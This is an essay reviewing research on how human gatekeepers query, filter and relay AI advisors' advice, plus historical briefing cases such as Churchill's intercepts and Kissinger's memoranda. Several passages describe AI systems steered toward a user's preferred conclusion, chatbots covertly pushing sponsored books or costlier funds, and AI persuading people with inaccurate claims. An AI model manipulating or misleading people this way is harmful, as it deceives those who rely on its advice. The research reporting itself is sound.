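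In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four models carry out nearly 5,000 complete statistical analyses of three datasets. Each dataset came with a fixed hypothesis, such as that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some instructions were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two further versions told the model to look for results that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of them openly encouraged dubious methods.

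The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the strongest of these instructions than under the one that called the hypothesis implausible. But calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. When a second AI system rejected flawed analyses, the gap between the extremes narrowed but did not close.

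This partly contradicts Parikh's finding that a stated preference alone moved nearly every model. The difference in tasks probably explains it. Parikh's models had only the user's hint and their own preferences to rely on, whereas Bertran and colleagues gave theirs a dataset to analyze. If so, an analyst who attaches the full file and happens to reveal her opinion will do limited harm, but one who asks the AI advisor to argue for approval and then presents the result as its assessment can change the outcome a great deal.

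### Asking until the answer suits

A gatekeeper who wants a certain answer may be able to get it by asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose she wants the port contract approved, and the AI advisor recommends approval in 20% of runs, with each run independent. If she asks ten times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Asking three times gives her a 49% chance. She can then pass on a genuine answer word for word without mentioning the other runs.

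This kind of selection removes most of the information in the answer. Suppose half of all contracts are sound, and the advisor approves sound ones in 80% of runs and unsound ones in 20%. After a single run, an approval means the contract is 80% likely to be sound. If the analyst runs the question ten times and reports any approval she gets, the minister sees an approval for practically every sound contract, but also for 89% of the unsound ones. An approval then raises the probability that a contract is sound only from 50% to 53%. Reporting the majority answer would be much safer, because if the runs are independent, an unsound contract will get six or more approvals out of ten less than 1% of the time.

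Real runs are not independent in the way this calculation assumes. They share a model, a question and a set of documents, so whatever caused one refusal will probably cause another. If the analyst asks again within the same conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier answer. The analyst also rarely knows the approval rate for the particular contract she is reviewing. Different sets of individual rates could average 20% across many contracts, and ten runs per contract would give quite different results depending on the set.

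| How the advisor reaches an average of 20% | Contracts with at least one approval in ten runs |
|---|---|
| It approves every contract in 20% of runs | 89% |
| It approves half of the contracts in 40% of runs, and the others never | 50% |
| It always approves a fifth of the contracts, and the others never | 20% |

As a model becomes more consistent, it gets closer to the bottom row, where the analyst gains nothing by repeating a question. Some tests already come close to this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had language models play patients who consulted another model about what care they needed. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and medical scenario, the simulated patients chose correctly in all ten runs or in none. Seo and colleagues repeated 268 of their questions five times and got identical answers, because they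 had set the models to choose the most likely word at every step.

Longer tasks leave more room for variation. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, models given the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions, and different choices of method explained much of the disagreement. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one data analysis task and recommends running such a task many times. An institution should therefore expect its AI advisor's answers to vary more when it asks for a full appraisal than when it asks for a short fact.

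Consistency also doesn't stop an analyst from rewording the question or changing the model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an analyst could change a study's conclusions this way. Social scientists often have language models label texts, for instance as economically left-wing or right-wing, and use the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, and reduced random variation in the models' answers as far as possible. For 2,361 hypotheses, they compared the conclusions supported by the models' labels with those supported by human labels.

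When the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. When the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. An analyst who chose only among the seven best models could still invent or hide a difference in nearly 70% of cases. Each combination was a reasonable choice, so a reader who saw only the one the analyst reported would have had no reason to object.

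Baumann and colleagues use the term LLM hacking for any wrong conclusion that comes from such choices, even by accident. Someone who picked a prompt at random would have drawn a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time even with the best models. The style of the prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical analysis could explain. That is an average effect, though, and a person who searches through roughly a hundred combinations needs only one that gives the desired result.

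False findings were most frequent, at close to 70%, where the human labels gave a borderline result. If advice follows the same pattern, a gatekeeper has most influence over close decisions like the port contract, where either recommendation would look unremarkable. The comparison is limited because, with thousands of labels, small errors can turn a significant result into a non-significant one, while errors of that size would hardly affect a written recommendation. The models were also older, with GPT-4o among the strongest, although moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in one family lowered the error rate only from 37% to 32%.

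### What an unskilled asker loses

Gatekeepers may get a poor answer from the advisor even when they are not trying to steer it. The trial by Bean and colleagues is the most detailed test of this, and it began with people rather than simulated patients. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant to each scenario.

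Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked, but at least once per scenario. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person handled up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

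The models did better on their own than when people used them. When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. These people were no better at choosing a course of action than the group without a model, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The group without a model had 1.76 times their odds of naming one.

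Bean and colleagues could trace where the knowledge went missing, because they had the transcripts.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

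On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. The first drop came largely from the users' questions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Several people mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real-world conversations about health, also found that people seeking treatment advice from chatbots often asked leading questions.

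The models also contributed to the first loss. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened when people chose among the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.3, and 39% were relevant, so their selection was only slightly better than the full set of suggestions. This may be the more worrying finding for gatekeepers, because selecting from an advisor's answers is a large part of their job, although they usually know more about their subject than these participants knew about medicine.

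All three models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may ask for missing symptoms more reliably. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether their users would benefit. Their results support that doubt, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on related examination questions while the people who used it scored below 20%. Simulated patients outperformed the real participants, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A ministry that wants to know how well its analysts use an AI advisor would therefore have to test the analysts.

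### Trained gatekeepers and busy decision-makers

These results are a good reason for an institution to let practised staff do the asking. In the medical trial, the models that worked alone were given the whole scenario, as an advisor would be if an analyst attached the complete file. A minister between meetings is more likely to type a couple of lines and leave out something important. She is also likely to reveal which answer she hopes for, and Parikh's results suggest that she would then get it more often. An analyst can keep the minister's preference out of the prompt and has time to run what Helming and Marsh call a swap test. This means asking again with a different stated concern or audience and checking whether the recommendation changes.

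The medical trial did not include trained askers, however, and knowing the subject may not be enough. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Skill can also be misused, since someone who has learned that a stated role can turn "buy" into "sell" can exploit the effect as well as avoid it.

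Much of the benefit may also come from habits that take little training, such as attaching the full file and asking an open question. An institution could build these habits into a standard form that a minister could use as easily as an analyst. The experiments therefore support asking carefully more strongly than they support letting only trained staff use the AI. However, a direct comparison of trained staff with the decision-makers they serve would be better evidence.

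An office also differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effects. The participants in the medical trial earned £2.25 each and decided alone. An analyst has colleagues who may spot an omission, but also a superior whose preferences she has learned over years and whose approval affects her career. In the work on repeated querying, researchers chose how many prompts and runs to try, so their results show what a determined person could achieve but not how often staff try it. Many of the tests also had a correct answer to score against, which the port contract lacks. Experiments with one question per user don't show what happens when an office adopts a single prompt for a whole class of decisions, as US government staff did with humanities grants, so that one person's wording affects every file.

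## Experiments on how advice changes when people pass it on

After an AI advisor answers, a gatekeeper has to turn the answer into something the decision-maker will read. In the port case, Silva left out the range around her central estimate, and Brandt left out the chance of a serious dispute. Researchers study such losses by giving people a message, asking them to pass it on, and measuring what the next person learns from it. Most messages in these studies came from people rather than an AI.

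### What a retelling loses

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants listened to recorded forecasts about house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue, then passed them on in their own voice messages. Each forecast predicted either a rise or a fall, and the speaker sounded either reliable or unreliable, for example by claiming to be highly confident or not at all confident. The participants passing on the forecasts had a better chance of winning $20 if their messages changed listeners' beliefs in much the same way as the originals did. Other participants heard either an original or a retelling, and judged what the original had predicted and how reliable it was.

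Retellings conveyed the prediction fairly well but lost most of the information about reliability. Changing the forecast from a fall to a rise moved beliefs about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) among people who heard the originals and by 0.88 among people who heard retellings, a loss of about a third. For reliability, the corresponding figures were 1.18 and 0.12, a loss of about nine tenths.

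Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability. Lack of space does not explain this, because the longest tenth were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30% of those mentioned it. Retelling made weak forecasts seem stronger and strong ones seem weaker, but did not make forecasts sound more certain on average. Listeners therefore reacted to weak and strong forecasts about equally, whereas people who heard the originals changed their minds twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one. If briefs lose information in the same way, a minister will put too much trust in the AI advisor's guesses and too little in its well-founded conclusions.

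Graeber and colleagues found a similar loss when the forecasts included a percentage estimate and a percentage confidence level. People still remembered how reliable the speaker was, since they could report it accurately when asked afterwards, and they considered it as important as the prediction. Even when the researchers paid them to convey both, about 70% of the information about reliability disappeared, against 30% of the information about the prediction. A reminder on the screen while people were recording eliminated this difference. Graeber and colleagues conclude that reliability doesn't come to mind while people are talking.

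The decision-maker's own question may therefore affect whether they hear how reliable the advice is. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people who ask for information almost never ask how reliable it is. Answers mentioned reliability more often when the question hinted at it. The port minister asked only whether to approve the contract. If she had also asked how sure the advisor was, Silva would have been more likely to think of the range.

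These participants spoke from memory, whereas an analyst writes with the raw output open on her screen, so she should lose less by accident. But Graeber and colleagues cite work by Carlson in which people lost some political information even when they passed it on in writing. An analyst may also have a one-page limit, which the participants did not have.

Graeber and colleagues studied a single retelling, but a brief may go through several people. Psychologists have studied longer chains since Frederic Bartlett published his work on retelling stories in 1932. In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had chains of ten people pass on information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains, because people adjusted them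 to fit what they already believed about the risk. A ministry passes advice through fewer people and keeps documents, but its staff also have opinions about foreign investors before they read the advisor's answer.

### How much of an AI's advice professionals keep

In a field experiment at a large German savings bank, professionals added their own views to an AI's advice. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues trained a model to predict which personal loans would default. They then asked 27 bankers to rate the risk of ten loans each and recommend whether a customer should invest, once before seeing the model's risk rating and once after. The bankers could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation.

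The bankers moved their risk ratings towards the model's, but their final ratings were still almost one step away on a seven-step scale. Their final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases. They saw only the model's risk ratings, so they did not knowingly overrule its recommendations in the other 30%. Their advice was about as accurate as the model's, so involving a banker could have changed the recommendation a customer received on about three loans in ten without making the advice measurably better or worse overall.

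The bankers made the final decision, and nobody asked them to report the model's view faithfully. Their changes would count as substitution only if the customer believed the advice was the model's. A ministry that lets analysts revise an AI advisor's conclusion should expect similar changes, and the minister will need to know whether the conclusion she is reading is the AI's or the analysts'.

### How labels affect trust and checking

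Silva credited the AI advisor at the top of her page, while Brandt mentioned it in a footnote. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how such disclosures affect trust in the person who makes them. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*, and trust fell in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, didn't help.

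Schilke and Reimann found the penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked AI, but still present. They attribute it to legitimacy, because readers see using AI as a departure from how the work ought to be done. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher, quotes another finding from the paper, that people trust someone who admits using AI even less than they trust an AI doing the same task alone.

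The penalty may depend on the setting and on how much the disclosure explains. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found no penalty from some AI disclosures, and about two thirds of its participants preferred detailed ones. Schilke and Reimann say in a University of Arizona article that it is unclear whether the penalty will last as AI becomes more common.

A drop in trust also doesn't always change what people do. In the second stage of the bank experiment, 130 customers decided whether to invest in ten loans, first without advice and then with it. One group learned that a banker had worked with an AI. Another received the same advice but heard only about the banker. The first group followed the advice about five percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had just over 40 people, so the true effect could plausibly lie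 anywhere between a fall of 13 points and a rise of 2, and people may still follow advice less often when they are told about the AI.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling a draft as AI work changes how carefully people check it. They gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to find deliberate errors in up to five documents. The instructions attributed identical drafts to an AI tool that the manager had used, to an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or to a human employee called Alex. Across all the managers, the label had no detectable effect on the quality of checking or on how often they asked for another review. Managers in the AI tool group scored an average of 0.48 out of 1 for accuracy in finding errors. A minister may therefore check a page labelled "AI" no more carefully than a colleague's work, and she may not check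 either very carefully.

The label did affect managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, about 23% of the 1,261 managers in an earlier survey. When these managers believed that the draft came from an AI employee rather than a tool, their accuracy score fell by 0.07 from 0.44, or about 16%. They asked for another review in about 72% of cases instead of 50%. They also assigned themselves nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and the AI eight points more. This group probably included only about 60 managers for each label, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, an office that treats its AI advisor as a colleague may check the advisor's work less well and feel less responsible for mistakes.

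Others also left out an important qualification when they passed on Wiles and colleagues' study. The consulting firm BCG, where several of the researchers work, summarised Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. According to the summary, managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. It does not mention that there was no average effect, or that the drop occurred only where AI agents were already on organisation charts. The 18% figure may come from a later version of the paper, since HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes one from July 2026. But a manager who read only the summary would expect the effect in any organisation.

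### Why a gatekeeper might hide the AI or give it the credit

Gatekeepers who want to be trusted have a reason not to mention that they used AI. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the use of AI than when the user admits it. Suppose a minister would trust an analyst 18% less if she admitted using AI and 30% less if somebody else exposed it (the 30% is only illustrative). She would then lose less trust on average by hiding it, as long as the chance of exposure was below 60%. She might put that chance close to zero if nobody else can see her queries, but a query log that others actually read would raise it.

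In other situations the analyst gains by crediting the AI. *Advice from artificial intelligence (2024)*, a review of 120 studies, describes an experiment in which people preferred an AI's advice on arithmetic and a human's advice on reading emotions. An analyst could use these preferences by attributing the trade forecast to the AI and the judgment about the company's owners to experienced staff, regardless of who produced them. Crediting the AI can also protect her if the advice is unwelcome or turns out badly. The shift in responsibility that Wiles and colleagues found suggests that some managers would accept this excuse.

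These experiments show that staff have an incentive to hide or stress the AI's part in the advice. They don't show how often staff do so, because no gatekeeper chose how the advice was labeled.

Gatekeepers may also have feelings about the AI itself. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, an experiment from the Australian National University, randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch a video summarising evidence that AI raises productivity, one summarising evidence that it displaces workers, or a placebo. The video on job losses made managers 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt or advocate AI. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move a typical manager from the middle of the placebo group to about a third of the way up from the bottom. The productivity video had no significant average effect, although it increased advocacy among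 managers who knew little about AI.

The "gatekeepers" in that title are managers who influence whether their firms adopt AI. The experiment measured their intentions and found that fear of job losses can reduce people's willingness to speak up for AI. None of the managers passed on an AI's advice, so the experiment cannot show that worried staff distort answers. But an analyst with the same fear would have a motive to dwell on the advisor's mistakes, or to tell the minister that the work still needs three analysts.

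PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on four experiments in which people in advisory roles read that a client had also consulted another human or an AI. The findings suggest that clients can damage their relationship with a professional by using AI to check the professional's advice. A minister who starts querying the AI advisor herself may therefore gain information but get less effort from her analysts.

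### Whether a gatekeeper shields the decision-maker

Someone who relays the advice might also protect the decision-maker. A good analyst will notice when the advisor has invented a court case, and the advisor cannot directly persuade a minister who never talks to it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate test with real money, people gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity when persuaded by the AI than when persuaded by professional fundraisers. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders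 were making things up.

Other studies found weaker effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)*, 450 people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, either alone or after talking to an AI or another person. Those who talked to an AI found its advice more convincing than others found a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. The results may differ partly because Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise donations, whereas these participants discussed a decision with an advisor. If so, an AI advisor without a goal of its own would be less dangerous to a minister than one whose developer or user wants a particular outcome.

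A brief might protect the minister from the AI's influence simply by being short. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues used wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly. When they limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was only about as persuasive as the best human group, debaters who had received extra coaching. A one-page brief would similarly limit how many claims reach the minister, which would weaken the AI's influence but not remove it.

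The gatekeeper, meanwhile, gets the advisor's full output. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations (2026)*, 2,012 people chose an e-book, some with help from a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles. About 61% of those who talked to the most persuasive version picked a sponsored book. Few noticed the steering, and labelling the sponsored books barely helped. Analysts know more about contracts than shoppers know about unfamiliar books, but an analyst persuaded without noticing would pass the argument on in good faith.

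An analyst's doubts about the AI advisor might offer the minister some protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)* found that human persuaders were least successful when they argued for false claims they did not believe. An analyst may therefore be less convincing when she passes on a false claim she doubts, but the minister gets no such protection if she believes it.

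A less persuasive adviser also does less good when the advice is right. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds, one of which was always worse because of its fees. A chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Revealing that a bank with a financial interest had provided the chatbot did not weaken its influence. Human advisers' effects were smaller than the chatbot's, by 9.9 points for the better fund and 13.6 points for the worse one. If chatbot and human promoted the better fund equally often, investors would do better with the chatbot only if they did so more than about 58% of the time. Replacing an AI's persuasion with a human's therefore helps mainly when the advice is often wrong.

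In these persuasion experiments, the humans made their own arguments instead of relaying an AI's. The review of 120 studies also covers only advice that people receive directly from an AI. The bank experiment comes closest to comparing direct with relayed advice, because a third group of customers received the model's advice without a banker.

Customers followed the advice more often when a banker had been involved. On the four loans where the model and the bankers gave identical advice, 79% of final decisions matched it when it came from a banker working with AI, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points, and it was larger for riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in the banker, rather than believing the banker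 made the advice more accurate.

This is evidence against the idea that a human intermediary makes people more cautious about an AI's advice. The bankers also did not protect customers by making the model's recommendations more accurate. Customers with a banker involved still earned about 45% more from their final decisions, because seven of the ten recommendations they saw were right. Yang and colleagues warn against expecting the same benefit where the AI is unreliable. If most of the recommendations had been wrong, the banker's involvement would probably have led customers to follow more bad advice.

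## Historical cases from intelligence briefing and leaders' staff

Staff who brief a president or prime minister pass on advice every day, sometimes for years, and wars may depend on what they leave out. The stakes were lower in the experiments above, where people who retold forecasts or rated loans could win $20 or ten euros. In the five cases below, the advice came from codebreakers, intelligence agencies or a scientist rather than an AI. Historians know these cases well partly because something went wrong, so the cases show how gatekeepers gain influence but not how often that influence does harm.

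### Churchill and the original messages

In August 1940 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, objected to getting his intelligence in digests. He told his staff that he wanted documents in their original form, an instruction he later printed in his war memoirs. He also had one aide, Desmond Morton, look through everything and submit what seemed most important, so Morton still filtered what Churchill saw.

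That September Churchill asked to see every decrypted message from Germany's Enigma cipher machines. The codebreakers were soon decrypting far more messages than one person could read, so the head of the Secret Intelligence Service chose which ones to send him. One file of these deliveries, in the document collection History Commons, includes a Japanese official's telegram from Berlin about evacuating schoolchildren from cities. Another consists largely of Churchill's correspondence with his commanders about the contents of intercepts.

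Reading original reports gave Churchill more real authority over his generals, because he often knew as much about the enemy as they did. In May 1941 he told General Archibald Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, that the text of a decrypted German report was more impressive than the paraphrase. The report described the German troops at Tobruk as exhausted. Under pressure from London, Wavell attacked that month and again in June, and both attacks failed.

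The decrypt was genuine. But its author, General Friedrich Paulus, had gone to Africa partly to restrain Erwin Rommel, the German commander there, so he had a reason to stress how weak the troops were. An analyst who knew this could have warned Churchill. Churchill's reading habits contributed to the defeats, but so did German anti-tank guns and unreliable British tanks.

### Decrypted Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor

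American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the code name Magic, well before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. According to CIA (1946), a summary of the congressional inquiry's findings on intelligence, the services kept distribution extremely limited to avoid alerting the Japanese. The readers were President Franklin Roosevelt, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, and a small number of officers and officials. Couriers brought the messages in locked pouches and normally took them away afterwards, so a reader could not easily compare one week's messages with another's.

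In this case the leader was in the small circle with access to the intelligence, and the commanders in Hawaii missed information. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of Pearl Harbor. The army had translated the message by October, but nobody in Washington sent it to the commanders in Hawaii.

The message looks more important now than it did then. In her 1962 history of the attack, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the warnings were hard to pick out from a mass of irrelevant or misleading information. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Japan had not told its diplomats about the attack, so no diplomatic message could have named the target. Wider distribution might have made the Hawaiian commanders more alert, but it would also have increased the risk that Japan would change its codes.

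According to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) blamed the commanders in Hawaii and the War and Navy departments, and a minority of the committee also censured Roosevelt. Restricted access was therefore one cause among several.

A ministry that lets only three analysts query its AI advisor takes a similar risk. The minister may get a good brief, while the raw output never reaches a harbour engineer who would have noticed a crucial detail in it.

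### Kissinger's memoranda and Nixon's daily brief

John Helgerson, a former senior CIA official, recounts in the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief* (2016) that Richard Nixon partly blamed the intelligence agencies for his defeat in the 1960 presidential election. After Nixon won in 1968, the CIA opened an office in a New York basement and sent a sealed envelope to his secretary every morning. A month later it learned that she had been stockpiling the envelopes unopened. Nixon asked Henry Kissinger, his incoming national security adviser, to look through them and decide whether they contained anything he should read.

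Kissinger had already told the CIA that nothing would reach Nixon without his approval. He then stopped the agency from sending Nixon any National Intelligence Estimates, which are long assessments that the US intelligence agencies produce together. He argued that no single agency should put its views directly to Nixon at the expense of the others. A CIA officer pointed out that the estimates represented all the agencies, but Kissinger did not change his mind. He also proposed that the CIA finish its daily brief in the evening instead of the early morning. The news would be 12 hours older when Nixon saw it, but Kissinger would have time to add his own comments.

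A gatekeeper can also distort what the leader says to the source. Shortly before the inauguration, Kissinger told Richard Helms, the CIA's director, that Nixon wanted him to brief the National Security Council at the start of each meeting and leave before the policy discussion. Helms thought this was ridiculous. At the first meeting Nixon invited everyone to stay for lunch, so Helms stayed throughout, then and at every later meeting. Nobody raised the supposed instruction again, but Helms could test it only because he and Nixon were in the same room.

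In March 1970, Andrew Marshall was reviewing President Nixon's morning reading package for Kissinger. Marshall (1970), in *Transmittal of memorandum on President's reading package*, explained that it contained the CIA's brief and a memorandum that White House staff prepared for Kissinger's signature. Judging by his notes in the margins, Nixon might have read just the memorandum. It covered only about a third of the items in the CIA's brief, so he may never have seen the rest. Marshall thought the omitted items were probably less important, because the staff put a lot of thought into their selection.

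The staff also added material. In the period Marshall examined, the National Security Council's staff supplied 60% of the memorandum's items and two officials in the White House Situation Room prepared another 20%. The remaining 20% reproduced items from intelligence agencies' publications. The memorandum mixed intelligence with policy analysis, which CIA analysts were not supposed to do. Members of one group told Marshall they valued the memorandum because they could use it to prepare Nixon for issues they would soon raise. Such framing begins before a leader knows there is a decision to make. In another group, a staff member described people scurrying around at the end of the day to see what they had. The quality of Nixon's information on a region therefore depended partly on how well organised the staff covering it were.

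Hardly anyone in this chain knew what Nixon read. Only about one package in six came back with a comment from him. The CIA's writers chose items partly by what the newspapers were covering, and included some only for the record, in case somebody later accused them of missing something. The secretaries of state and defense also received the CIA's brief, and Marshall worried that they might not know the president seldom read it.

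The evidence conflicts on whether Nixon read the CIA's daily brief. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President’s Daily Brief (1970)* (2007) highlights Marshall's remark about a "widely shared suspicion" that Nixon never read it. But some copies came back to the agency with Nixon's initials during the transition, and Kissinger's assistant, Lawrence Eagleburger, recalled that Kissinger used CIA material heavily and left documents for Nixon to read. Harvey (2020) notes that whole pages of the daily briefs from these years are still redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check what the memorandum left out.

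Kissinger also improved some of the material. He made the CIA separate facts from analysis and asked how accurate its earlier estimates had been. When a military team briefed him using only the highest estimates of Soviet strength, he and two colleagues questioned the team closely and said afterwards that they were not satisfied. Nixon might not have had the time or patience to do this.

Nixon chose this arrangement himself, and it would be hard to blame any particular foreign policy failure on it. His successor, Gerald Ford, had a CIA officer brief him in person from July 1974, when he was still vice president, until November 1975. Kissinger remained national security adviser throughout that period, but he had much less control over access to a president who wanted to hear from the CIA directly.

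### Lord Cherwell and the bombing estimates

Kissinger controlled a flow of documents, whereas Frederick Lindemann, the physicist who became Lord Cherwell, had influence because Churchill trusted him to explain figures. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, Churchill kept Cherwell's statistical section as an independent department outside the normal machinery of government. One of its original functions was to answer Churchill's questions at short notice and put figures into charts. Other scientists and departments could also advise Churchill, but Cherwell was the scientist he listened to most.

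This sometimes helped Churchill learn things his air force had not told him. Cherwell doubted the results of British bombing, and in 1941 he had an official, D. M. Butt, investigate them. Butt's findings were even worse than Cherwell expected, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. Only about one in three aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

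On 30 March 1942 Cherwell sent Churchill a one-page calculation of what bombing could achieve by the middle of 1943. Each bomber would make about 14 flights and drop about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime. He estimated from German raids on British cities that each ton made 100 to 200 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers. If half their bombs fell on the 58 largest German towns, he wrote, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes, and there was little doubt that this would break their spirit.

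Henry Tizard, another senior scientific adviser, checked the same calculation and got a much smaller result.

| Assumption or result | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Bombs carried to Germany | about 400,000 tons | about 200,000 tons |
| Share that would hit built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Bombs on built-up areas | about 200,000 tons | at most 50,000 tons |
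| Damage per town, compared with British towns already bombed | about 10 times | 3 or 4 times |

Tizard noted that Cherwell's figure of 14 flights per bomber implied the loss of every aircraft built, which would leave the force no larger at the end than at the start. He thought bombing on the smaller scale would do great damage but not decide the war. Cherwell replied that he had wanted only to show that bombing could do a lot of damage, and that he had used a round figure of 10,000 bombers partly to spare Churchill the arithmetic.

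Cherwell also wrongly assumed that 40 tons of bombs would make 40 times as many people homeless as one ton, although later bombs would often hit houses already in ruins. At his rate of 100 to 200 people per ton, 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless, possibly far more than lived in the towns.

The evidence on morale was also weaker than the page suggested. Cherwell wrote that investigation seemed to show that losing a home was most damaging to morale, and cited signs of strain in Hull. The Zuckerman Archive's *A.I.3c (Air Liaison)* (1942) dates the government's survey report on Hull and Birmingham to 8 April, nine days after he wrote. Cherwell did have some earlier figures. Butt (1942), in *Letter, D.M.B. Butt to SZ, 24/2/42*, asked the scientist Solly Zuckerman to define numbers he had prepared for Cherwell on casualties, bombs and housing. Bernal (1961), in *Letter, J.D.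 Bernal to the 'Times', 27/4/61*, recalled that morale and production in Birmingham had not suffered much, and that Cherwell concluded that German cities needed heavier bombing. Bernal had sided with Tizard in the dispute, and scientists on that side shaped much of the later writing about it.

Tizard sent his criticism to the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, and to Cherwell. Churchill heard some doubts by other routes. Sinclair told him that the forecast depended on four conditions, including that half the bombs hit their targets. The government also asked a judge, John Singleton, to assess what bombing could achieve. Singleton listed the uncertainties and conflicts of opinion but did not resolve them, so his independent inquiry gave Churchill little reason to change his mind.

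Cherwell's page cannot have caused the decision to bomb German cities, because the air force had made the morale of German civilians its main target six weeks earlier, in a directive of 14 February. On 2 April, Baker (1942) compared Cherwell's tonnage estimates with those of Arthur Tedder, a senior air force officer, and found only slight differences (*Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*). Weapons and Warfare also cites an army general's observation that Churchill settled bombing policy almost entirely with Charles Portal, the head of the air force. Cherwell contributed a simple numerical argument for a disputed policy when the navy was demanding the bombers for other purposes.

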